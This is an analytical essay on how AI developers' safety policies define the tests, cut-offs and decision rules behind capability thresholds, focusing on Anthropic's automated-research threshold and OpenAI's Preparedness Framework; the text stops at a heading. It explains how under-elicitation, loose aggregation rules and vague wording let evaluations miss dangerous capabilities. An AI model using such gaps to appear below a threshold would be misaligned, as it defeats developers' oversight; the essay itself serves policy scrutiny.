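# How Precisely AI Developers' Safety Policies Define the Measurements Behind Their Release Thresholds

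## What a threshold must state before anyone can test it

In a frontier AI safety policy, a developer of advanced AI models names the abilities it would consider dangerous in a model and commits to certain safeguards before releasing, or continuing to develop, a model that has them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The policies most often name help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. When a developer releases a new model, it tests for these abilities and publishes the results and its conclusions in a report that most of the industry calls a system card.

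The idea of a responsible scaling policy goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a research non-profit then called ARC Evals, argued that people who want a moratorium on AI and people who find the worry premature could both accept such a policy, because accurate enough tests would halt development where dangerous abilities appear and let it continue otherwise. Companies would also gain practice that later regulators could use. Sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their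 thresholds.

All of this depends on the condition about accuracy. METR conceded at the outset that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

### From a feared harm to a release decision

METR's own example was biological weapons. The feared harm is that somebody causes a pandemic with a pathogen they could not have made unaided. The developer works out how that might happen and which ability of an AI model would make it possible, in this case talking an untrained person through laboratory protocols. The capability threshold is a description of that ability, usually in words. Nobody can safely observe the ability at work in the world, so testers use an indicator evaluation, a test whose result counts as evidence for or against it. The test consists of tasks, each a single problem, such as finding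 the fault in a failed experiment. One run of the model at one task is an attempt. Testers combine all the attempts into a score, and the developer compares it with a cut-off, the value that it treats as a warning or as evidence that the model has reached the threshold. People then weigh the score alongside other tests and expert opinion and reach a judgement, which comes before the decision about release.

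Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, computing budget, repeated attempts or further training. Ruling out a capability means showing, with stated confidence, that the model is below the threshold. Failing to show that the model is above the threshold is a much weaker result, which a short or careless test can easily produce.

The difficulty of estimating harm pushes developers to set thresholds on capabilities, though it would be more natural to limit harm itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes capability levels as a proxy for risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, calls them "a compelling compromise" for biology in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work from expected harm, which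 is the number of attacks in a year times the chance that an attack succeeds times the harm from each success. For cyberattack, they had to start from an estimate of worldwide damage whose 90% confidence range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For biology, they found the evidence too thin to support any number.

Reaching a threshold does not by itself block a release. According to METR, a developer whose model could help with bioweapons may still deploy it, provided that users cannot get that help from it and thieves cannot steal the model. Anterola and colleagues recount that in April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber risk, the lower of the two levels in its policy, and released it with extra safeguards and a trusted-access programme. The companies at Seoul promised to withhold a model only where safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. Under the European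 Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with EU law, developers likewise add safeguards and then reassess the risk. A developer that wrongly places a model below the threshold therefore releases it without the safeguards its policy promised. If the developer wrongly places the model above the threshold, it loses time and money, and its users face some needless refusals.

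### Ten things to state

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) asked for observations so specific that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met a threshold. To meet that standard, a developer must write down everything two competent testers need to reach the same verdict on the same model. This information, the measurement specification, consists of ten items.

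1. The quantity being estimated. This means which ability, in whose hands, compared with what. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that developers often fail to settle whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Testers who fill that gap differently will measure different abilities.

2. The task set. If the developer does not fix the problems and their number, a tester can pick an easy set or a hard one. A model that met the answers during training will also score higher than it should.

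3. The exact model version, and whether its safeguards are on. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens fails a test about pathogens, whatever it knows. Developers also make several versions before a release, and a result may belong to one that no customer ever uses.

4. Elicitation. The EU code wants it to match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Without a stated standard, a low score may reflect a weak model or a tester who did not try hard. On one simulated attack on a corporate network, Anterola and colleagues report, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

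5. Attempts per task. A model that succeeds on one run in five will usually fail a single attempt, yet in ten attempts it will succeed at least once about nine times in ten. A reader who does not know the number of attempts cannot interpret the score.

6. The aggregation rule. An average over all attempts describes how reliable the model is. The share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, written pass@k, describes what a persistent user could get out of it. If the rule is missing, a tester can report whichever figure suits, and the same goes for combining several evaluations: one high score might be enough, or all of them might have to be high.

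7. The treatment of uncertainty. Two successes in ten attempts fit a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, by the interval that Anterola and colleagues give. Someone who sees only "20%" will take a rough guess for a measurement.

8. The cut-off and the safety buffer. The buffer is the margin between the cut-off and the capability threshold, which allows for measurement error and for progress before the next test. The UK government recommended deliberately low trigger points for this reason. With no buffer, the first clear warning may arrive when the model is already past the threshold.

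9. The decision rule. Suppose the range of uncertainty straddles the cut-off. If the developer has to rule the capability out, the model counts as above; if somebody has to prove the capability present, it counts as below. Leave this unstated and the same data support both verdicts.

10. Who decides, and who may change any of these. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that risk levels fixed in advance, as the EU code requires, stop a developer from adjusting its tolerance just before a release, although the developer still chooses the level. If nobody has fixed them, the developer can move the line after seeing the score.

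Much of this is ordinary good practice in testing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators document or report nearly everything in the first seven items. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the EU. It does not cover the interpretation of results, which includes cut-offs and decision rules, so an evaluator could follow it fully and still have no way to reach a verdict from a score.

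### One sentence, rewritten

Consider an invented threshold: "the model can meaningfully help a novice." It sounds like a standard until someone tries to apply it. The novice might be a school-leaver or an engineer with no biology. "Help" needs a comparison, perhaps with a search engine or with last year's AI models, and "meaningfully" needs an amount. Even "can" is open, since a model might give good advice once in fifty attempts, or only after a week of work on the prompts. Here is one way to fill the gaps, with numbers that are invented too:

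> The quantity is the share of failed laboratory experiments that a person with one year of university biology, working alone, could fix with the model's written advice. With a search engine and no AI, the same people fix 15%. Testers use 150 faults from a private set. They train a copy of the release version further so that it no longer refuses, and test it with all filters off. They may spend up to two weeks improving prompts and tools on separate practice problems, and each attempt may use up to a million tokens. The model makes ten attempts at each fault, and an attempt succeeds only if two experts both mark it as sufficient. The model's score is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over the faults. Testers report a 95% confidence interval that reflects the variation between faults. The capability threshold corresponds to a score of 60%. The cut-off is 40%, which leaves 20 points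 for error and for six months of progress. The model counts as below the threshold only if the whole interval lies below 40%. The head of safety gives the verdict. Only the board may change this rule, never during a test, and it publishes each change with its reasons.

If a model scores 33%, with an interval from 27% to 39%, the developer has ruled out the capability. A model that scores 35%, with an interval from 29% to 41%, counts as having reached the threshold, even though its most likely value is below the cut-off. People could and should object to nearly every number in the rule, but two testers who dislike it would still reach the same verdict.

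Anterola and colleagues propose a rule much like this. A model would trigger stronger safeguards when its rate of completing a 32-step simulated network attack is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, fixed software around the model and a number of trials registered beforehand. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero, so that one lucky run does not decide the result. But with the type of interval they chose, the lower end exceeds zero after any success, so a single completion is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of trials, which they leave to whoever registers the test: a model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten trials and a 79% chance in thirty. Rules should be written out in full because nobody could have found this problem in a sentence about meaningful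 help.

Even a fully specified threshold requires judgement. The UK government thought it unlikely that anyone could define a set of tests that reliably detects every risk, and wanted developers to consider unexpected findings and expert forecasts as well. A rule can include such evidence and stay testable, for example by letting it move a verdict from below the threshold to above it, but never the other way.

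### Vague, wrong or unpublished

The complaint that a threshold is imprecise can refer to quite different faults, and what fixes one will not fix another.

Vague wording leaves a tester with no rule to apply. Pistillo cites the criticism that observers could reasonably differ over "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase from OpenAI's original policy. Testers cannot settle what "meaningfully" means by collecting more data about a model, so someone has to rewrite the sentence.

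A precise number can also measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Anterola and colleagues divide the making and use of a biological weapon into six stages and find that existing tests concentrate on planning and on parts of enhancing the agent. There are no agreed AI tests for formulation and delivery, the stages where they see the gravest potential consequences. A model might therefore answer 90% of written questions correctly while the people it advises still fail in the laboratory. The invented rule above has a mild form of the same problem, because experts judge whether the advice would work and no novice tries to follow it. Automatic grading can make this worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testers who use it are drawn towards whatever a machine can easily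 score. A narrower confidence interval would not solve this problem, so the developer needs evidence that connects the score to the harm, such as a trial with real novices.

A developer may also have a complete rule but keep it private. Anterola and colleagues say that outsiders have difficulty verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold partly because companies often rely on internal tests. Some secrecy is sensible, because future models may learn published questions in training. California lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full text for five years and describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit. Still, a developer could publish its number of attempts, aggregation rule, cut-off and decision rule without revealing any questions. If it publishes none of them,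 only an auditor with access to the files can find out whether it has a private rule or no rule at all.

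## Anthropic's policy: numbers removed and a threshold rewritten

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. The changelog at the back of the policy often gives reasons for the revisions, and it shows that Anthropic has removed most of the numbers that once governed testing.

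Anthropic's policy still defines one threshold with a number. The company considers much stronger precautions necessary if the pace of AI progress doubles because AI is doing the research. In November 2026, it told investors that it had reached this threshold, one day after stating in a system card that its newest model had not reached it.

### The numbers of 2023

Several of the early rules used effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. A model trained with three times the computing power of its predecessor, by methods three times as efficient, has nine times the effective compute. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. It set a safety buffer of 6x so that it could detect when a model was still a factor of six short of a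 dangerous capability. It set aside 1% of compute for elicitation. For autonomy, a model's ability to operate and copy itself without human help, it listed placeholder tasks and used work that takes an expert two to eight hours as its benchmark.

The 6x margin is large enough to cover the 4x testing interval. If a model passed its tests with exactly a sixfold margin, Anthropic would test the successor before effective compute had grown more than fourfold, so the successor would still be at least a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold.

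| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Match the effort expected of potential adversaries | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| Safety buffer | 6x effective compute | Informal estimates of how scaling and research will change results | No figure |
| Time between assessments | 4x effective compute or three months | 4x effective compute or six months | A risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a "significantly more capable" public model |
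| Autonomy | Placeholder tasks and a benchmark of two to eight hours of expert work | A checkpoint that prompts further testing | One element of a threshold for sabotage, described in words |

Anthropic made most of these changes in October 2024 and gave a reason for each. It said that specific methods such as the 1% and the 6x could become outdated as research advanced. It also said that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. According to Anthropic, the three-month schedule had led teams to favor frequent testing over thorough testing. The company also no longer believed that the autonomy level it had first chosen called for the next tier of safeguards. It replaced prespecified tests with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each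 threshold.

Anthropic was probably right to remove the 1% computing budget, because a tester could use all of it on a bad prompt. Matching the effort of a real adversary is a better aim, but one tester may picture a lone student and another a funded laboratory. An auditor could have checked compliance with the old rule from computing records, whereas compliance with the new one is open to argument.

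Anthropic dropped the 6x figure because it concluded that the science of evaluation could not support confident predictions about any precise buffer. This means nobody could have known in 2023 whether a model had a sixfold margin. Removing the figure made the policy more candid, but readers still do not know how much warning Anthropic's tests give.

### What Anthropic admitted in 2024

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. One was that it finished a round of tests three days late. Another was that it replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with others it thought better, although, on one reading, the policy required it to amend the text first.

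The other two shortfalls affected the results. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. Anthropic also had not designed its evaluations in one domain, which it did not name, to establish the 6x buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques.

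Leaving out best-of-N can by itself change a verdict, because a model that usually fails on a single attempt may well succeed once in ten, and a user who can recognise the correct answer can then use it. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said that an internal report disclosed the gaps. It did not publish figures for how much higher the scores might have been, so outsiders must rely on its judgement.

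Anthropic could find these lapses because the promises in version 1.0 were specific enough to check. Version 3.4 has neither an elicitation quota nor a stated buffer, so the same testing today would not breach it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents at length, objects more broadly that version 3.0 broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new document's basic design principle is flexibility.

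### What version 3.4 leaves open

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic acknowledges it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that their ideas of good risk assessment may be very different.

Anthropic's policy defines the quantity to be estimated better than it defines the other nine items in a measurement specification. To meet its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, a model must let a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do without a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A tester would know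 from this whom to imitate and what to compare with. The threshold for known weapons is less precise. It specifies users with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, but it requires the model to "significantly help" them without stating how much help that is.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer interprets the policy. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's management. Anthropic must publish and log each change, but it may do so on the day the change takes effect.

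The policy leaves most of the items in between unspecified, including the task set, number of attempts, aggregation rule and treatment of uncertainty. It specifies which models a risk report covers, but not whether testers should switch off those models' safeguards. Only the threshold for automated research has a cut-off in the policy. Anthropic gives the cut-offs it uses for biology in its system cards and risk reports.

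### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic worries about automated research because AI that speeds up its own development could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It added a threshold for this in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress.

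In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the lower level, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's risk report from that month and found its argument inadequately supported. It criticised the sample size and question framing of the survey behind the argument.

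Version 3.0, released two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, described the required acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles the rate at which models improve or that it doubles researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, published in April. It said on its policy page that this did not significantly change the substance, but acknowledged in the changelog that the rewording involved "some substantive changes".

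The two readings are far apart, as Anthropic's own example makes clear. AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means doubling the exponent. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, and a company that fits both into one year must achieve 81x in that year. In general, if a baseline year multiplies effective compute by g and the year in question multiplies it by G, then

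pace relative to baseline = log G ÷ log g.

A gain of 18x looks like double 9x, but its pace is log 18 ÷ log 9, or about 1.3.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress by much less than a factor of two. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, since companies also buy more computing power for training. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, in a simple economic model known as Cobb-Douglas, doubling labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.4, the square root of two.

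In Anthropic's example, the normal 9x consists of 3x from computing power and 3x from algorithms. Doubled productivity would raise the algorithmic part to about 4.7x, because 3 to the power 1.4 is 4.7. The total would be 3 × 4.7, or about 14x a year, which is 1.2 times the baseline pace. To reach 81x with computing power still growing 3x a year, algorithms would have to improve 27x. Because 27 is 3 to the power 3, that is three times their old pace, and on the same assumptions it would take nine times the labour.

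Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration and its cause, Cotra estimates four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten once the easiest ideas are gone and further improvements get harder. Cotra calls this very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. A company whose staff reported such a speed-up would be far past the threshold on the reading Anthropic rejected, but close to it on the reading Anthropic adopted.

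In July, Anthropic rewrote the threshold again to settle how it applies when AI speeds up research while everything else slows down. For example, if growth in computing power faltered, progress without AI might fall to 4x a year, and AI might lift it to 16x. AI would then have doubled the pace from what it would have been without AI. But 16x is only about 1.3 times the earlier pace of 9x, so under version 3.4 the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, with AI making up for the slowdown elsewhere, whereas it wants to detect the start of AI improving itself ever faster. It says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

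The result is a threshold that Anthropic can reach in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a dramatic acceleration, which must satisfy all of the following:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. It uses two baselines, and progress must be double both. One is the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
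- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

If effective compute grows 9x a year, it triples in the six months between risk reports. At double that pace, it grows ninefold, which exceeds the 6x safety buffer of 2023. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. But Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant, whereas it once used a fourfold threshold.

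### What nobody has defined how to measure

**Aggregate capabilities.** The policy names no index of capability. The public evidence rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index published by the research group Epoch AI. Doubling the yearly rise in such an index is equivalent to going from a 9x to an 81x yearly increase in effective compute only if each point always represents the same multiple of effective compute. The index may also miss part of the ability in question. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most METR staff on the assessment thought Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but the models could be improving more slowly at deciding which research is worth doing.

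The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An estimate based only on released models is therefore lower.

**The baseline without AI.** Anthropic has to estimate what it would have achieved in 2026 without AI, because nobody can observe it. The second baseline, the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI, comes from history, but somebody has to decide when the help became significant. Suppose that effective compute grew 9x in 2024, 27x in 2025 and 81x in 2026. Measured by the logarithm of growth, the pace in 2026 is double that of 2024 but only a third faster than that of 2025 (log 81 ÷ log 27 ≈ 1.33). If AI contributed little in 2025, that year may set the baseline, which would leave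 the threshold some way off.

These numbers are invented, but the question arises in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 had causes other than AI. Anthropic also believed that AI had since become a key factor in keeping progress at the faster rate. Mowshowitz reports that METR measured acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. An Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), describes the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That comparison is easy to understand, but it differs from the two in the policy.

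**Plausible attribution.** AI's role in the doubling only has to be plausible, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the policy doesn't define what share of the doubling would count as substantial or give a method for estimating it. A company could withhold AI tools from some teams and compare their output, but that would measure productivity, the quantity Anthropic rejected. METR thought AI probably explained most of the acceleration, and Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

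In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE noted that the company was less confident than before of being below the threshold. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. With Anthropic's example of a 9x baseline, that pace would mean a gain of about 76x a year, compared with the 81x required to meet the threshold.

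In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The researchers could not settle the question, although they had the same private data and a number within 2% of the threshold.

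METR's later estimate, for October, was about two, and Mowshowitz gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. At a 9x baseline, the ends of that interval correspond to gains of 17x and 729x a year. These data can neither rule out a doubling nor prove one, and Version 3.4 does not state which Anthropic has to do.

### Met by the company, not by the model

On 26 October that year, Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale, which it then amended twice. Zinner compared the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two reports on 5 November.

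On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 together with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. METR (2026) had reached a similar view from tests of an early version, judging it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But METR made these observations on 23 September, before completing its assessment of the company, which used much more internal information.

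On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus again. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and the general pace of its progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed its earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Zinner concludes that both statements can be true, and the wording of the policy supports this. The policy says "observe or expect", so either is sufficient. A rate of progress is measured across a series of models, not from the single model a system card describes. Anthropic could observe no doubling in its results up to Mythos 5.2 and still expect one from the models it was building.

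Judging one model at a time can also hide an acceleration. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, called the risk from automated research low partly because the model's ability to speed up research was in line with current trends. If the trend is accelerating, every model can be in line with it while the company approaches the threshold.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for counting expectations. It told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished and the next round has begun. A company that waited for the scores would prepare its safeguards too late. Anthropic also said in the filing that it was still assessing the underlying data and the implications of meeting the threshold, and that it would report further.

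Four days before this filing, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, since progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic instead based its determination on what it expected from future models. Zinner does not dispute the determination, but points out that readers have too little of the forecasting evidence to assess its basis. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help competitors. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts for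 future models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the card's treatment of this threshold under a heading that accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

The undisclosed forecast is the main problem for an auditor. Anthropic could keep the words "observe or expect" and make "expect" testable by naming a measure, a date and a probability. For example, it could count the threshold as met once it sees at least a 50% chance that AECI will rise twice as fast over the next twelve months as it did in a named earlier period. Without a date, almost any developer that believes in rapid progress could say it expects a doubling eventually. Two people who agree on the forecast could also disagree about whether they expect a doubling if the policy doesn't say how probable it must be.

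### What depends on the difference

Reaching this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. Anthropic's own plans include doing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive logs of AI development and using AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour, systematically testing its models' alignment, and getting better at finding ways around its safeguards. It also lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

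One firm duty does depend on whether a model, rather than the company, has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed that threshold. If the company has crossed it only because of models it expects to build, then on a literal reading no existing model is highly capable and the duty does not yet apply.

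Another passage seems to support the opposite reading. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include risk reports subject to review by at least one outside expert, with no mention of a particular model. But Anthropic explains in a footnote that the list summarizes commitments made elsewhere in the policy and adds no separate ones, so the reader has to return to the rule about highly capable models. Anthropic also says it intends the threshold to reflect its definition of such models, so a reader could fairly argue that once the company has met the threshold, its best models should count as highly capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls like this one.

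A separate commitment can take effect earlier, before the model exists. If Anthropic has developed or "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The same determination could therefore trigger this commitment to delay while leaving the external review optional, depending on how soon "imminently" is and what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

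Anthropic can invite reviewers voluntarily, as it did when it gave METR the private August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for that report. Under the policy, the next risk report is due by February 2027. Unless the trust demands a review, whether Anthropic must have one will depend on whether it has concluded by then that a model in the report, and not only the company, has crossed the threshold.

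## OpenAI's and Google's policies: thresholds in words, cut-offs set elsewhere

OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, describe most of their thresholds in words. Both companies also say they use cut-offs, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds and Google calls alert thresholds. Neither company gives any of the values for these cut-offs in its policy.

OpenAI issued the second and current version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025 and promised to review it at least once a year. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document about its legal duties in California and the EU, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 wording in September 2026, when it first placed a model at the highest level for cyberattack. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1,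 dates from 17 April 2026.

### OpenAI's six thresholds

OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

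In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines two parts of this fairly well. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. But OpenAI does not say how much help is meaningful or how many novices must succeed. Suppose that 2 novices in 100 could make a known pathogen with the tools of 2021, and that 6 could do it with the model's help. Under OpenAI's definition, one tester could call that help meaningful because the success rate tripled, and another could disagree because 94 novices in 100 still failed.

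OpenAI classes a model as Critical in biology if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Its benchmark for "highly dangerous" is a new agent as dangerous as those in the top category of the US Centers for Disease Control. OpenAI doesn't specify how much an expert could do without the model, though some experts could presumably get part of the way.

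The High threshold for cyberattack concerns models that remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A model reaches the Critical threshold if, "without human intervention", it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks through flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The two thresholds therefore differ partly in whether targets are "reasonably hardened" or "hardened", and OpenAI defines neither term.

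OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A conceivable experiment would give some researchers a human assistant and others the model, then compare their output, but OpenAI does not commit to running it.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement contains the most definite number in the policy. OpenAI gives two indicators of fully automated AI research. The lagging indicator is that the model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a jump like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that such a jump took about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. If "several" means three months, OpenAI would have made fifteen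 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the indicator was met, or two and a half years' worth if it means six. Either is a lot of progress to make before a rule about halting development takes effect. The leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should give earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't specify which tasks the agent must be superhuman at or which scientists it must outperform.

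### From a score to a recommendation

OpenAI releases models too often to conduct a long study of each one, so it first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations. For each test, OpenAI chooses an indicative threshold in advance, a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI can then check the results with a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study, an assessment by outsiders or an attempt by human experts to get dangerous help from the model.

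OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged crossings that are real, and recall is the share of real crossings that are flagged. Calculating either requires an independent way of knowing which models have crossed the threshold. OpenAI had never placed a model at Critical before it designated Astra in September 2026, so until then it had no confirmed crossings on which to check recall at that level. High recall is a sensible goal, but an auditor could not test whether OpenAI had achieved it.

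OpenAI's rules on elicitation are more concrete. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI aims to match the high end of what real attackers could get out of the model, including through further training if it plans to release the model's weights. It sets no budget of time, tokens or attempts.

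It also regards the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Taken literally, this means a result can show that a model is above a cut-off but not that it is below one. A model that scores 50 against a cut-off of 54, for example, might have a true ability of 50 or of 99. OpenAI says it incorporates this uncertainty into its assessments but does not say how.

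The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, receives a Capabilities Report with the test results. It can then decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If no scalable evaluation reached its indicative threshold, the group "may conclude" that the model is below High and Critical. OpenAI does not say what the group must conclude if one of four evaluations reached its threshold, or if three did. The group's decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

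The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without waiting for the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI introduced these rules, Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) called the new structure more sensible than the old one but expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially those for cyberattacks.

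### Astra

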